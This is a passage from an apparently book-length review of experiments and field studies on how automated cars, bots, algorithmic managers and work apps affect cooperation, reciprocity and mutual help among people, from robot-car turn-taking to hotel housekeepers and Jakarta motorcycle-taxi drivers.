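One pair that alternated for all ten rounds would add 6.7 percentage points to its cell, so a single pair could account for most of the gap between 24.7% and 32.0%. The effect of automatic braking on turn-taking was not statistically significant. Automatic braking did make people more willing to give way. Without messages, one driver gave way to the other in 34.6% of rounds with manual cars, 48.6% with automatic braking and 4.7% with automatic steering. The two zeros in the table cover 30 pairs and 300 rounds, and are much harder to put down to chance.

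Turn-taking needed two steps, and automatic steering interfered with both. First, a driver had to give way slowly and from far enough away for the other to notice and use the clear road. Braking gave people time for this by slowing the cars. Drivers with automatic steering sped up, so even when one moved aside early, it was probably too late for the other to benefit. Second, the other driver had to return the favour in the next round, and messages made this more likely. Manual drivers who could send messages did so 42.3% of the time. With automatic steering this fell to 15.3%, and many of those messages went unseen because the cars had already passed each other, so the other driver saw a message only 5.3% of the time.

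Shirado and colleagues also scored each drive by how far it benefited the driver and how far it benefited the other person. Purely self-interested driving rose from 13.6% of drives with manual cars to 79.3% with automatic steering. Much of this rise comes from the scoring rule rather than a change in the drivers' character. The rule counted a swerve by the machine as giving nothing to the other driver, because nobody had intended to give anything. People left the swerve to the machine in 88.3% of drives without messages and 71.0% with them, and the shares scored as purely self-interested were almost the same, at 88.0% and 70.7%. The 79.3% therefore probably measures little more than how often people used the device.

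### Supporting a decision or replacing it

Shirado and colleagues prefer the explanation that automatic braking supports a human decision, while automatic steering replaces one. When a car has stopped, its driver still has to settle with the other driver who goes first, but a driver whose car will swerve by itself can skip this and treat the other car as an obstacle.

This is plausible, but there was only one device of each kind, and the two differ in other ways. Braking takes time and gives people a chance to look at each other, while steering removes the crash and changes the payoffs. A different device that replaced a decision might leave more room for courtesy. *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (USC Institute for Creative Technologies, 2019) describes experiments in which 1,225 volunteers faced a social dilemma involving autonomous vehicles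 and cooperated more when they programmed the machines in advance. The volunteers handed over the act but still chose how to treat others. The robot cars that steered for their drivers had no such setting. Their designers could have built a car that gave way every second time, and it would have replaced the driver's decision just as thoroughly.

### More money and fewer crashes

Among drivers who could send messages, those with automatic steering earned an average of $0.654 a round and manual drivers earned $0.558. The steering group earned more than any other group, and more than the pairs in other groups who managed to take turns. Shirado and colleagues had expected automatic steering to reduce collective welfare, because nobody uses the clear stretch when both cars leave the road, but it raised earnings instead. The simplest reading is that the automatic swerve cost drivers so little that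 they no longer gained money by taking turns.

For the ten-hour worker, value fell as the count rose. The count rose here too, but it isn't obvious that anything of value was lost. If giving way is only a way to avoid a crash, the device did the same job with less effort, as traffic lights do at Jonker's road junction.

Shirado and colleagues reply that the steering group gave up the opportunity to deal reciprocally with another person, and they try to price that opportunity. The difference of 9.6 cents a round is 14.7% of what the steering group earned, so they say manual drivers paid a 14.7% "surcharge". The calculation is correct, but it measures what the opportunity cost, not what it was worth to anyone, because the experimenters assigned the cars at random and no manual driver chose to pay. To find out what people would pay, the experimenters would have to offer drivers the steering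 device and see how many turned it down.

The satisfaction survey gives some support to the idea of a loss. Regardless of their earnings, players were more satisfied with partners who had given way to them and much less satisfied with partners they had collided with. Earning more made players more satisfied with themselves, but not with their partners or their cars. People therefore seemed to value a concession for more than the money it brought them. *AI-Powered Individualism and Relational AI*, a set of lecture slides (Shirado, 2025), reports no overall difference in subjective satisfaction. Automatic steering removed most of the concessions but also most of the collisions, and the two effects may have roughly cancelled out.

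He uses the term "AI-powered individualism" for a pattern in which the cars coordinate successfully while the people in charge of them have no wish to coordinate. He proposes designing AI around the relation between two people instead of around each person separately. In one test of the idea, a language model suggested chat messages to pairs of strangers based on both people's survey answers, and the pairs then played a cooperation game.

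A road authority that recorded only journey times and crashes would have called the steering device a clear success. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* similarly notes that the experimenters found the effect on reciprocity because they tracked concessions from round to round, and that they would have missed it if they had measured only immediate performance. But the effect counts as a loss only if taking turns was good in itself or people would need it later.

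### When taking turns would have paid

The cars with both aids provide better evidence of harm, because their drivers did worse on the measure that determined their pay. These cars stopped at a fixed distance. If the driver pressed on, the car slowed by 75% and then left the road. Driving straight at each other was safe but slow, and it now cost more than swerving by hand (*c*\* > *c* in the payoff table). The best choice therefore depended again on what the other driver did, and pairs again earned the most by alternating.

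With messages available, pairs took turns in only 5.3% of rounds, compared with 24.7% for manual cars. Drivers with both aids also took longer to reach the goal than manual drivers. Shirado and colleagues attribute the delay to people driving straight on more often once they knew they could not crash head-on, and then having to wait while their cars stopped and slowed down.

Shirado and colleagues consider whether drivers relied on the automatic swerve because steering by hand took too much effort, and answer that drivers with both aids often did swerve by hand. But those drivers rarely alternated. Without messages they took turns exactly as often as manual drivers, so the whole difference lies among the pairs who could communicate. Drivers with both aids used the messages only 17.7% of the time. It seems that removing the danger also removed the reason to say anything, and that without the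 messages people gave way now and then but seldom settled into taking turns. That conclusion rests on 15 pairs in each of two cells, and on 8 rounds of turn-taking against 37.

### Switching the steering off

A supplementary experiment with 60 more people, all of whom could send messages, tested whether the effect would last after drivers lost automatic steering. Half the pairs drove manually for five rounds and then had automatic steering for five. When it came on, they immediately gave way much less often, swerved later, drove faster and sent fewer messages. The other pairs started with automatic steering, lost it after the fifth round and hardly changed their behaviour. They gave way no more often than the experimenters estimated they would have with the steering still on, although giving way was now the only means of avoiding a crash.

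Shirado and colleagues conclude that recovery may take effort and time. Other effects have outlasted their cause. For example, parents' lateness persisted after day-care centres withdrew a fine that had increased it. But the pairs who lost the automatic steering had never taken turns, so they failed to form a habit in five rounds rather than to recover one they had lost. Testing recovery would require pairs who learned to alternate, then had the automatic steering for a while, and then drove manually again. Five rounds is also very little time, and with only 15 pairs a modest recovery could have escaped notice.

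In *We need to focus more on the social effects of AI*, an article for *The Economist*, Christakis (2023) goes further than the experiment. He blames automatic braking as well as steering for eroding reciprocity, but braking made people give way more in the experiment. He also writes that crashes became more frequent when people drove without the aid, whereas the research paper reports that switching the steering off had no meaningful effect on how pairs behaved.

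### Real cars and virtual cars

Driving toy cars on a screen is similar to playing a video game, so drivers might have been ruder than they would be to somebody they thought of as real. *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) compared driving robot cars with driving virtual cars on a computer-generated copy of the same road. The experiment had 240 people in 120 pairs, again with 15 pairs in each of eight conditions. The conditions varied by whether the cars were robot or virtual, whether they had automatic steering, and whether the drivers could send messages. Participants had to show that they knew whether the cars physically existed.

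Without automatic steering, people drove differently when they believed the car was real. When pairs could send messages, crashes fell from 22.7% of rounds with virtual cars to 10.7% with robot cars, and turn-taking rose from 17.3% to 24.7%. When pairs could not send messages, crashes fell from 18.7% to 11.3%, but turn-taking also fell, from 15.3% to 4.7%. People with robot cars swerved later, and without a message to explain it, a late swerve is hard to recognise as giving way.

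With automatic steering, turn-taking was zero in all four conditions. The players' comments fit this. One driver with automatic steering aimed only for the largest bonus and "wasn't really concerned about the other driver". Another, whose robot car had no automatic steering, ended up alternating with the other player and wrote, "I am courteous in real life".

The follow-up may not be a fully independent repetition, because its robot-car results nearly match those of 2023. Turn-taking with messages is 24.7% in both, and without messages the figures for turn-taking and crashes each differ by one round out of 150. The paper also cites a 2022 preregistration for the remote-driving experiment and a separate 2023 one for the virtual cars. Some of the robot-car sessions are probably the same in both studies, although the paper doesn't state this. If so, the new evidence comes from the virtual cars,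 where none of the 30 pairs with automatic steering took turns.

The follow-up also weakens the case that drivers felt they had lost anything. Among players with virtual cars and no messages, automatic steering raised total earnings over ten rounds by $1.23, from about $5.12. It raised satisfaction with their own driving by 0.54 points on a scale from −2 to 2. Satisfaction with their partner rose by 0.40 points, which could be chance but shows no sign of resentment.

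### How far this carries over to traffic

Drivers in these experiments risked only a bonus of at most $1.50. Shirado and colleagues accept that people in actual cars might be more cautious. Few drivers would accelerate towards an oncoming lorry just because their steering system had always worked before. The device in the experiments was also highly reliable when cars approached head-on, and people rely less on a machine they have seen make mistakes.

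Most drivers also do not meet the same stranger ten times in a row. The pairs are more like neighbours on a narrow lane than drivers on a motorway, where someone who gives way can expect the favour back only from other people, if at all. That kind of courtesy depends on shared customs, such as the "Pittsburgh left" mentioned by Shirado and colleagues, a local habit of letting an oncoming driver turn left first when the lights change. Such customs take years to form and involve thousands of people, so ten rounds between two strangers cannot show whether they would erode, or how fast.

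The experiments also gave both drivers the same equipment, so they didn't test a road where only some cars steer themselves. On such a road, a driver without the device might have to swerve for everyone who has it, and could lose time and receive less courtesy. That would be a much clearer harm than any on the toy road.

### Bots that help by making mistakes

The same researchers had earlier found that simple machines can improve coordination between people. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, put 4,000 people into 230 networks of 20 positions each. Each player chose one of three colours and saw only the colours of directly connected neighbours. The players had five minutes to reach a state where every position in the network differed in colour from all its neighbours, and they earned more the sooner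 they did so.

Groups made up only of people solved the puzzle in 20 of 30 games, with a median time of 232.4 seconds. They often got stuck because each player was minimising clashes with immediate neighbours. A network can reach a state in which two neighbours still share a colour but no single player can reduce their own clashes any further. Someone then has to make a choice that looks wrong locally. The number of clashes a player can see is an incomplete target, and minimising it fails here even though everyone wants the same result.

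In some networks, three bots replaced three people. Bots that always minimised their own clashes did not help, and neither did bots that picked a colour at random 30% of the time. Bots that picked at random 10% of the time, placed in the three best-connected positions, cut the median time to 103.1 seconds, and their groups solved 17 of 20 games. They also reduced deadlocks between people who had no direct link to a bot. Only this combination of randomness and position, out of nine tested, differed significantly from people alone, so the result calls for some caution. But a test across all the groups also found differences, and in a further experiment with 340 people, the bots worked about as well when players knew they were bots.

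These bots left people to make all their own decisions, which fits the contrast between supporting and replacing. But the colour game doesn't test courtesy, because nobody has to give anything up for anyone else. A public-goods game comes closer, since each player has to decide whether to contribute to something that benefits everyone. Shirado and Christakis ran one with 1,024 people in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (2020), and cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4% when bots intervened in who was connected to whom. According to Christakis, a few bots that took without contributing could also make such a group stop cooperating altogether.

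Satisfaction was a poor guide to whether the bots helped in the colour game too. The more randomly the bots behaved, the less satisfied players were with their partners, even in groups the bots were helping.

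## Workers who give less advice when an algorithm evaluates them

In the driving experiments, a machine took over the act of giving way, but software can also reduce help that it neither performs nor measures. Many employers now use algorithmic management, in which software assigns, times, monitors or evaluates people's work. Granulo, Caprioli and colleagues (2024) report in *The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* that workers gave their peers less and worse advice when an algorithm managed them, although their own work was about as good as before.

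### Slogans for a van-rental company

Granulo and colleagues worked with a German van-rental company and paid about 1,000 people from an online labour platform to write slogans for its social-media advertising. They randomly assigned each worker to be guided and evaluated by either an algorithm or a person. After the workers had written their slogans, the researchers asked them to advise others on how to write a good one.

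Workers evaluated by the algorithm offered roughly 20% less advice, and their advice was worse. Slogan quality did not differ significantly between the groups. If each group had about 500 people, a test would usually detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, which researchers generally regard as small. The algorithm therefore probably had little effect on the slogans.

A company that looked only at slogans would have had no reason to prefer the human evaluator, and a good reason to prefer the algorithm if it cost less. This is an unusually clear example of counted output holding steady while uncounted help falls. It isn't Goodhart's law, because the slogans were as good as they seemed. It also differs from the case of the ten-hour worker, who helps less in order to produce more. Here, workers gave advice after writing their slogans, so the two tasks did not compete for time,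 and workers under the algorithm did not write better slogans.

That suggests people became less willing to help, although they may also have become less confident. Someone who doesn't know how an algorithm evaluates a slogan may feel less able to tell others how to write one.

As in the order-processing experiment, the workers dealt with strangers on a single occasion, so the result may not carry over to colleagues. An employer who noticed that workers were giving less advice could try to require or reward it, though formal helping policies can create other problems.

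### Evidence from real colleagues and imagined workplaces

*Deployment of algorithms in management tasks reduces prosocial motivation* (Granulo and Caprioli, 2024) reports five studies with 3,153 participants in total. The researchers pre-registered all five, recording their plans in advance, which left them less room to pick favourable results afterwards.

In a survey of transport, distribution and logistics workers, those managed by algorithms were less inclined to help colleagues, even after the researchers controlled for organisation size, job satisfaction, gender and income. Unlike the slogan experiment, the survey covers people with real colleagues. But the workers were not randomly assigned to algorithmic management, and firms that use it may also run with fewer staff or set stricter targets. The workers also reported how inclined they were to help, which may differ from how much they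 helped.

The link was weaker among workers who had regular social contact with one another. Granulo and colleagues therefore recommend shared break rooms, team rotations and social events. This is sensible, but the survey can't show that a new break room would get workers helping each other again, since workplaces where people mix may have been friendlier to begin with. The advice is also hard to follow if the software keeps people apart, as an app that sends hotel housekeepers from room to room might.

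In another experiment, participants read a short description of an imagined manager who either evaluated performance or planned work and schedules, and who worked either alone or with an algorithm. The algorithm reduced participants' motivation to help only when the manager used it to evaluate people. A further study of human involvement also found a reduction when human managers evaluated people with an algorithm's help. Involving a manager therefore doesn't seem to remove the problem, although the researchers did not vary how much of the decision the manager made.

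This is weak evidence that scheduling software is harmless, because participants only spend a few minutes reading about a workplace. They can report how they would feel about helping, but they do not experience a rota that keeps them from meeting each other, like the one in the repair workshop.

### Seeing colleagues as objects

Granulo and Caprioli attribute the effect to objectification, or seeing people as things or tools rather than as individuals with thoughts and feelings. An algorithm that evaluates workers treats them as sets of measurements. If workers come to see each other in a similar way, they may feel less concern for a colleague who is struggling. The researchers report that management by algorithm led people to objectify others more, and that this explains why they had less desire to help. The contrast between evaluation and scheduling fits this explanation, because a score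 reduces a person to a number more plainly than a rota does.

The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Random assignment shows what an algorithmic manager changes, but not which of those changes made people less helpful. The algorithm might lead workers both to see one another as objects and to doubt that anyone will recognise good work. If the same people tend to have both reactions, those who objectify others most will also help least, even if the doubt is the only cause. A stronger test would keep the manager the same and change only how workers see each other, perhaps by telling some of them more about the people they are advising.

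### Later experiments with volunteers and sliders

Doubt about the evaluator seems to matter. In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) asked 1,491 American volunteers to write a fundraising message for a food bank and told them that either people or an AI system would judge it. Some volunteers could earn a bonus for quality. The experimenters timed everyone without telling them.

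The effect depended on how much the volunteers cared about the cause. Those who considered food shortages a lower priority spent just under five minutes on the message when they expected human judges and no bonus. With an AI judge they spent 36 seconds less, and the gap was 40 seconds among those who could earn a bonus. More committed volunteers showed no detectable difference.

The nearest equivalent to giving advice was an optional extra task, writing hashtags for the campaign. Among the less committed volunteers without a bonus, those with an AI judge spent about 10 seconds (16%) less on it. As in the van-rental result, people cut back on something nobody required of them. But they also cut back on the main task, and the hashtags helped a charity rather than another worker, so the experiment is not a replication.

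Volunteers considered the AI less fair than human judges and, especially, less able to recognise an effective message. When Abel and colleagues adjusted for doubts about its ability, the gap in writing time among less committed volunteers shrank by about a quarter. Objectification could explain some of the rest, but the experimenters did not ask volunteers how they saw one another. Telling some volunteers that the AI would look for sympathetic and relatable messages changed their beliefs about its criteria but did not make them work harder.

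Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025), in *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*, found that control by a human could cause the social damage. In their online experiment, 244 workers earned money by moving sliders to the middle of a line, each paired with another participant who acted as the employer. Before each round, either the employer or an algorithm decided whether the worker had to reach a minimum score to earn anything. Workers placed about 2.4 more sliders, on an average of roughly 28, when the employer imposed the minimum, but their output did not change when the algorithm imposed it.

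Each worker then received 100 points and could send some to the employer. The experimenters tripled whatever the worker sent, and the employer could return a share. Workers whose human employer had controlled them were less likely to send anything. A human employer who imposes a minimum shows distrust, and workers may have distrusted the employer in return. The algorithm, which in fact decided at random, gave them less reason to feel distrusted.

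These results concern trust in an employer rather than help for other workers, so they don't contradict the van-rental experiment. An algorithm might cause less ill will towards the employer and still weaken goodwill among the staff. Testing this would require an experiment that measures both.

Survey evidence is also mixed. *Challenge or Hindrance?* (Liang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 660 gig workers about "prosocial service behaviours", such as going out of one's way for a customer. Algorithmic control could encourage or discourage these behaviours, depending on whether workers saw it as a challenge or a hindrance. According to *How to break free from the "tool" dilemma?*, most quantitative research on algorithmic control has measured outcomes such as service performance, stress and autonomy, and has paid less attention to sustained cooperation. The 20% fall in advice is therefore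 a single experimental result and may not be typical of workplaces.

### Lower pay without the usual resentment

Employers may welcome it if people resent an algorithm less than a human boss, but resentment is also an informal check that protects workers. People who feel cheated complain, slow down, warn newcomers or leave, so a manager who underpays them faces consequences that no contract specifies.

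In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI managers weaken it. They built a workplace in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make things, and recruited 382 players as workers. Each worker had three ten-minute attempts to make an iron pickaxe. After each attempt, a manager rated the worker beginner, intermediate or advanced, which earned a bonus of 0, 20 or 50 cents respectively.

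Some workers had a skilled human player as their manager, and others had a skilled player who received recommendations from an AI program. The same program managed a third group by itself, using rules people had written about how quickly a player should progress. A different program, trained on people's ratings of gameplay videos, managed the rest.

| Manager | Ratings of "advanced" | Average bonus per round | Perceived fairness, compared with a human manager |
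|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46% | 29 cents | |
| Human advised by rule-based AI | 31% | 26 cents | no significant difference |
| Rule-based AI | 1% | 18 cents | no significant difference |
| AI trained on video ratings | 1% | 11 cents | lower |

Workers under the rule-based AI earned about 40% less than those under human managers, yet they thought their treatment just as fair and stayed just as motivated. Dong and colleagues fitted the program to human ratings and did not design it to save money. Under human managers, workers rated lower than they had rated themselves felt much less fairly treated than workers who got the rating they expected. This gap was less than half as large under the rule-based AI. The researchers think people take a low rating less personally when it comes from a program, although they measured fairness and motivation rather than anger.

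Workers in the Minecraft experiment whose human managers had AI advice did not know about it, because the game told them only that their manager was a human player. Participants in the vignette experiment knew that the manager was using an algorithm. This may explain why a human manager restored the normal response to a poor rating in Minecraft but did not restore the motivation to help in the imagined workplace.

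The 40% cut applied only to the bonus. Everyone also received a fixed $7.80, so average total pay fell by only about 4%, from about $8.67 to $8.34. Workers could not talk to each other, so they could not learn that other managers paid more. Compared with human managers, the rule-based AI seldom rated workers above their own estimates, but there was no clear evidence that it rated them below those estimates more often. Workers probably take less offence at missing out on a generous rating than at receiving an insulting one.

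Workers were less tolerant of the AI trained on video ratings, which cut the bonus by about 60%. Both perceived fairness and motivation fell. Workers may have objected to the size of the cut or to the way the AI judged them, and the experiment can't separate the two. Fousiani, Cremer and colleagues (2026), in *When algorithmic managers fail to fulfill their promises*, also found that employees saw outcomes as less fair when an algorithmic manager broke a transactional promise, one about concrete terms such as pay. The reaction was stronger when the algorithm had no human-like traits.

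Workers who were promised a rate can check their pay against it, whereas the Minecraft players had only their own opinion of their skill to go by. An employer who uses an app to pay less than the agreed rate should therefore still expect anger. Unfairly low ratings are harder to detect, especially for people who never compare theirs with anyone else's. If algorithmic evaluation also makes workers less willing to advise one another, they may take longer to discover that somebody else earns more for the same work.

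## Mutual help among hotel housekeepers and motorcycle drivers managed by apps

The van-rental workers who gave less advice under an algorithm were strangers, each working alone. Hotel housekeepers share corridors, supply closets and a lunch room, so they have far more chances to help one another and return the favour. In *Working Together*, Spektor, Fox and colleagues (2025) describe how an app, which they give the pseudonym "UpKeep", fits into these relationships at a unionised, mid-sized hotel on the American West Coast. They spent three days there in May 2023 and interviewed 60 people, including 37 housekeepers, whom the hotel calls room attendants.

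Spektor and colleagues say they do not show any causal effect. The hotel had used UpKeep for 15 years, and the researchers had no hotel without it for comparison. Attendants had so little time that the researchers interviewed them in groups for ten minutes. The interviews were in English, and the more fluent attendants did most of the talking. The research team included a member of UNITE HERE, a hotel workers' union. The study is therefore much better evidence of how people work around an app than of how the app has affected them.

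### How UpKeep runs a shift

Attendants used to receive a list of rooms on paper and decide for themselves which to clean first. UpKeep's purpose is to get particular rooms ready as quickly as possible, because hotels depend on satisfied guests who come back. A shift goes roughly like this:

1. In the morning, the software and a human dispatcher produce a list of 14 rooms for each attendant, who sees it on a phone.
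2. The software ranks rooms by priority points. It may put an important guest's room first even if the attendant is working somewhere else in the building.
3. The attendant marks each room as in progress and then as completed, so that managers know which rooms are ready for guests.
4. When a guest asks for something, such as towels, a member of staff enters the request. A timer starts as soon as the request becomes a task for a particular worker.
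5. If the worker has not responded after 15 minutes, UpKeep alerts someone such as the dispatcher or a housekeeping manager. If nobody takes the task, further alerts go to guest services or more senior supervisors.
6. UpKeep keeps a record of who made the request, whether the worker read it and when the worker finished.

The housekeeping department generates more than 3,000 service and maintenance tickets a month. These records sometimes protect workers. When a guest reported a missing suitcase, a manager used UpKeep's records to find the person who had handled the bags, who insisted that all the bags were there. The guest then found the suitcase in the car's trunk. UpKeep cannot discipline or dismiss anyone, and Spektor and colleagues heard of no manager who used it for discipline.

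Attendants and housemen, who carry linen and supplies to the floors, can also create tasks for one another. A supervisor may therefore see a request that one colleague makes to another.

### Help that leaves little or no record

An attendant who finds a trashed room asks for help through the UpKeep app, and a houseman or a manager comes to clear out the rubbish. The app records her request but not the work they take over from her. The hotel measures workload in credits, at about one credit per room with adjustments for harder ones, and managers don't change the credits during the shift. One manager said he keeps track in his head and makes corrections later, when he does his paperwork. In this hotel, helping and updating credits compete for a manager's time, because he can't do both at once.

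Even less of the dispatcher's knowledge is in the system. Most hotels let the software hand out new tasks, but this one leaves this to a dispatcher, whom the researchers call Dana. During one visit, attendants kept phoning to report "do not disturb" signs, and Dana gave them other rooms from a list of 33 unassigned ones while adding up credits in her head. She recognised all 38 attendants on duty by voice and knew each one's seniority and section. She had a written list of the sections but found it more confusing than relying on memory.

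This is local practical knowledge in Scott's sense, and it has limits. Attendants complained that dispatching was slow and that Dana seemed to ignore some requests. While the researchers listened, one attendant ran up and down a corridor because three of the rooms Dana offered her also had "do not disturb" signs. Automatic dispatch might be quicker, but the hotel would lose the phone calls in which Dana and the attendants sort out who can take on what.

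Asking for help through UpKeep also takes effort. Attendants have to scroll through menus and type in English, often with wet or gloved hands. One of them, Yuki, finds it easier to look for an extra pillow herself than to enter a request for one. At least 12 attendants and housemen preferred to speak by phone, by radio or in person, and staff learn which supervisors answer messages and which would rather take a call. Paper took effort too, since attendants used to report repairs on a three-part form.

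The app can also take up break time. Another attendant, Violet, has to recharge her phone at lunch. It is only half charged when she goes back to work, and when it dies she writes down her "do not disturb" rooms on paper. Spektor and colleagues point out that attendants use breaks to talk about the day and any confusing tasks. They did not measure how much of this talk attendants had lost, and a better battery might restore some of it.

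### The microwave on the landing

Yuki met a houseman in the cafeteria and told him she hadn't seen him all day. He had come to her floor to collect a microwave from a room but had left another on the back landing. She thought it was his job to take it downstairs. The conversation left her dissatisfied, and she asked the researchers whether she really had to "make a UpKeep for that".

Filing a ticket would have been harder for her than asking. UpKeep had no menu item for a stray microwave, so she would have had to write out the request in the middle of a busy shift. If the houseman had not responded, the app would have notified a supervisor, which Spektor and colleagues suggest might have felt like tattling. Colleagues who talk in person can explain themselves, bargain or let the matter drop, whereas a ticket filed in irritation leaves a record of the other person's delay.

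The episode is good evidence that people hesitate to use an official channel against a colleague, but it shows little about the app's effect. Yuki asked in person first, and she does not say that she filed a ticket afterwards. The houseman might well have left the microwave on the landing in a hotel without any app. If attendants come to feel that only a ticket gets results, tickets could gradually replace asking in person, but a three-day visit is too short to observe that.

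An earlier study, *Designing for Wellbeing* (Spektor, Fox and colleagues, 2023), found similar reluctance in workshops, interviews and design sessions with 75 unionised attendants between 2020 and 2022. One attendant hesitated to report linen shortages because other workers would then have to "run around like crazy". The app also prompted some of the help between attendants, who showed each other how to enter requests and asked whether anyone else had suddenly received five more rooms. Most participants were heavily involved in improving their workplaces, so they may have been more protective of their colleagues than the average attendant.

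When attendants worked from paper and linen ran short, they sometimes stole supplies from one another to protect their own room records. Many now use the app's chat to tell managers that they cannot finish a room. In this respect, UpKeep may have eased a conflict that an older metric had caused.

Hotel managers and academics are more worried about the future. Jianu, Ashton and Lugosi (2025) consulted both groups in a three-stage study, *Integrating algorithmic management in hotels*, and concluded that algorithmic management will intensify work and may stifle collaboration. These are expert predictions, so they add little to the evidence from people who already use the software.

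### Who chooses the next room

The West Coast hotel's union contract guarantees that attendants can choose the order in which they clean their rooms. The UpKeep app does not directly support this, so the hotel gives every room the same number of priority points, and attendants can press "come back later" until they reach the room they want. Management still requires them to clean important guests' rooms when the app assigns those rooms, and to log each room as they finish it. When the researchers asked whether they sometimes logged several rooms together anyway, the attendants laughed and said yes.

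This freedom seems unusual. Most of the hotels in the earlier study used settings that fixed the order of rooms, and the strictest settings showed attendants only one room at a time. Proof News' *More Stress, Fewer Breaks* describes how a comparable app, HotSOS Housekeeping, worked in Las Vegas before the local union won new terms. The app ranks rooms by check-outs, requests for early check-in and guests' VIP status. Elsa Roldan, a 64-year-old housekeeper, used to work her way down a corridor with a clipboard. After her hotel adopted the app in 2019, it sent her back and forth between floors with a heavy cart, and she sometimes spent 20 minutes just travelling.

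At a resort near Palm Springs, Luz Nuñez has to earn 420 credits a day, each representing about a minute of cleaning. A "do not disturb" sign used to give her extra time for the next room, but now the app assigns her another room instead. She logs her ten-minute breaks but works through them, more slowly. The record of her breaks is therefore wrong, as one would expect from Goodhart's law, but correcting it would not restore the extra time she has lost. Flores, another housekeeper there, finds the app useful because she can order a bedsheet or reach her supervisor with a tap.

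It is unclear whether the metric improved. Amadeus, which sells HotSOS, claims that the app raises housekeepers' productivity "by double digits" and that hotels using the software save an average of $166 per room per year. The union told employers that the zigzag routes were wasting time. Both could be right, since an app could help attendants prepare urgent rooms sooner and still make some of them walk much too far.

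The Las Vegas union raised its concerns in 2019 and reached agreements with major employers in late 2022. The app now mostly keeps attendants near their stations, the blocks of rooms they regularly clean. Attendants can choose the order in which they clean their assigned rooms, and they can clean a vacant room that isn't on their list. The union also got the app's location tracking switched off, although the software still records how long each room takes to clean. Unions in other cities have used these terms as a starting point for their own negotiations.

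Proof News reports lost time and missed breaks, not a decline in help, but the order in which rooms are cleaned probably affects help because it determines who is nearby. The West Coast hotel has about 30 rooms per floor, and two attendants usually work near each other. An app that keeps moving them between floors would separate them, as the cheaper rota separated the mechanic and the newcomer. *From Rhythms to Stop, Drop and Roll* (2025), a conference paper on hotel housekeeping, similarly argues that how such software affects workers' discretion depends partly on the point at which it enters the work.

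### Base camps in Jakarta

*Algorithmized Not Atomized* (Qadri, 2023), the most detailed account of Jakarta's motorcycle-taxi drivers, describes them as helping each other more than hotel staff do, even though they have no shared building, no employer in the usual sense, and an app that gives them work one trip at a time. Between 2019 and 2020, Qadri visited 30 groups of drivers who worked for Gojek and Grab, the two companies that dominate the trade, and met five to 15 drivers at each interview. She also interviewed 15 traditional drivers at four motorcycle-taxi ranks.

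The groups meet at "base camps", which range from well-built shelters to a blanket and a banner by the road. Drivers rest there, charge their phones and get advice, and they pay the bills from a common fund. Each group also has its own pooled insurance. A driver on a late trip shares a live location through WhatsApp, and somebody calls if the driver stops moving for a while. Drivers have set up an emergency response unit for accidents and robberies, which Qadri says arrives faster than help from the companies or the state. When an ambulance carries a driver or a driver's relative, members escort it to hospital and stop oncoming traffic.

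Drivers help each other with smaller troubles too. Melbourne Asia Review's *Solidarity among Jakarta's gig economy drivers* describes groups that assign members to watch the chat and send nearby drivers to help with a breakdown, an illness or a theft. Members also use the chat to share news of traffic jams, busy pick-up spots and changes in pay. In Pulitzer Center's *The Gig Workers Fighting Back Against the Algorithms* (2022), driver Budi Prakoso recalls that when he reported that his motorbike had broken down, a nearby member came to help.

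Nobody seems to have an exact count of the groups. A driver quoted by The Jakarta Post (2019) put the number around Greater Jakarta at 300, and Qadri refers to thousands of base camps across the city. Some of the help also goes to injured strangers, which is closer to hospitality than to mutual aid. For example, drivers formed Balang Ijo, or "Green Cross", in 2016 to give first aid to members and other motorists (The Jakarta Post, 2019).

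Many groups have presidents, treasurers, elections and a standard form for emergency messages. They are informal only in that their help takes place outside the companies' apps and contracts.

### What let mutual aid grow outside the app

Drivers help each other partly because they already did so before the apps. They waited for passengers at ranks called *pangkalan*, which had their own insurance pools. Many rank drivers moved to Gojek together and kept these habits. Drivers whom Qadri interviewed also attributed their groups to a communal way of life particular to Jakarta, where poor residents have long relied on each other for help that the state did not provide.

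But the new groups were not just the old ranks with phones. MIT GOV/LAB, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Qadri describe several differences between them:

| | Traditional rank | App drivers' group |
|---|---|---|
| Where drivers find passengers | At the rank, which mostly serves the surrounding area | Wherever the app sends them |
| Who gets the next passenger | The next driver in the queue | The driver whom the app selects |
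| What a new member means | Another rival for the same passengers | Another person who can help |
| How drivers treat visitors from other groups | With hostility or rudeness | With a place to rest and often a souvenir patch |

The third row may be the most important. Suppose 20 drivers at a rank share 100 passengers a day, so each gets five. A twenty-first driver reduces everyone's share by nearly 5%. If the same person instead joins an app with a million drivers, the others lose almost no income, so a base camp can welcome the newcomer. Too much recruitment can still hurt drivers as a whole. The Pulitzer Center article reports that jobs dwindled as Gojek signed up more drivers, but no driver has to blame this on a colleague at the same base camp.

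A study of food couriers in China offers some support for this explanation. In *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of the Algorithm-Mediated Labor of Online Food Deliverers* (2022), a courier says there is "no competition among us" because the algorithm assigns the orders. Couriers greet each other like acquaintances, experienced ones share their tricks, and many get help through groups on the messaging service WeChat. An app that made couriers race each other to claim orders might have a very different effect.

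Drivers also have time to help, since they can wait for orders at a base camp. The company pays them for trips, so their waiting costs it little, but the drivers are unpaid for that time. A hotel pays its attendants by the hour and so has a reason to fill any gap in their work, as the app did with Nuñez's.

Another reason is that drivers talk to each other through channels the companies do not run. Gojek's app was the first mobile app some of them had used, and once they had to carry a smartphone, joining a WhatsApp group was easy. This makes it hard to separate the effect of algorithmic management from that of easy messaging. One driver told Qadri that the traditional ranks had been less close-knit because WhatsApp did not exist when they were formed.

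The apps also gave drivers new reasons to need help. The work took them into unfamiliar neighbourhoods at all hours, and the apps drew customers away from traditional drivers, some of whom responded with violence. The first groups formed in 2016, partly for protection, and later negotiated agreements with the ranks.

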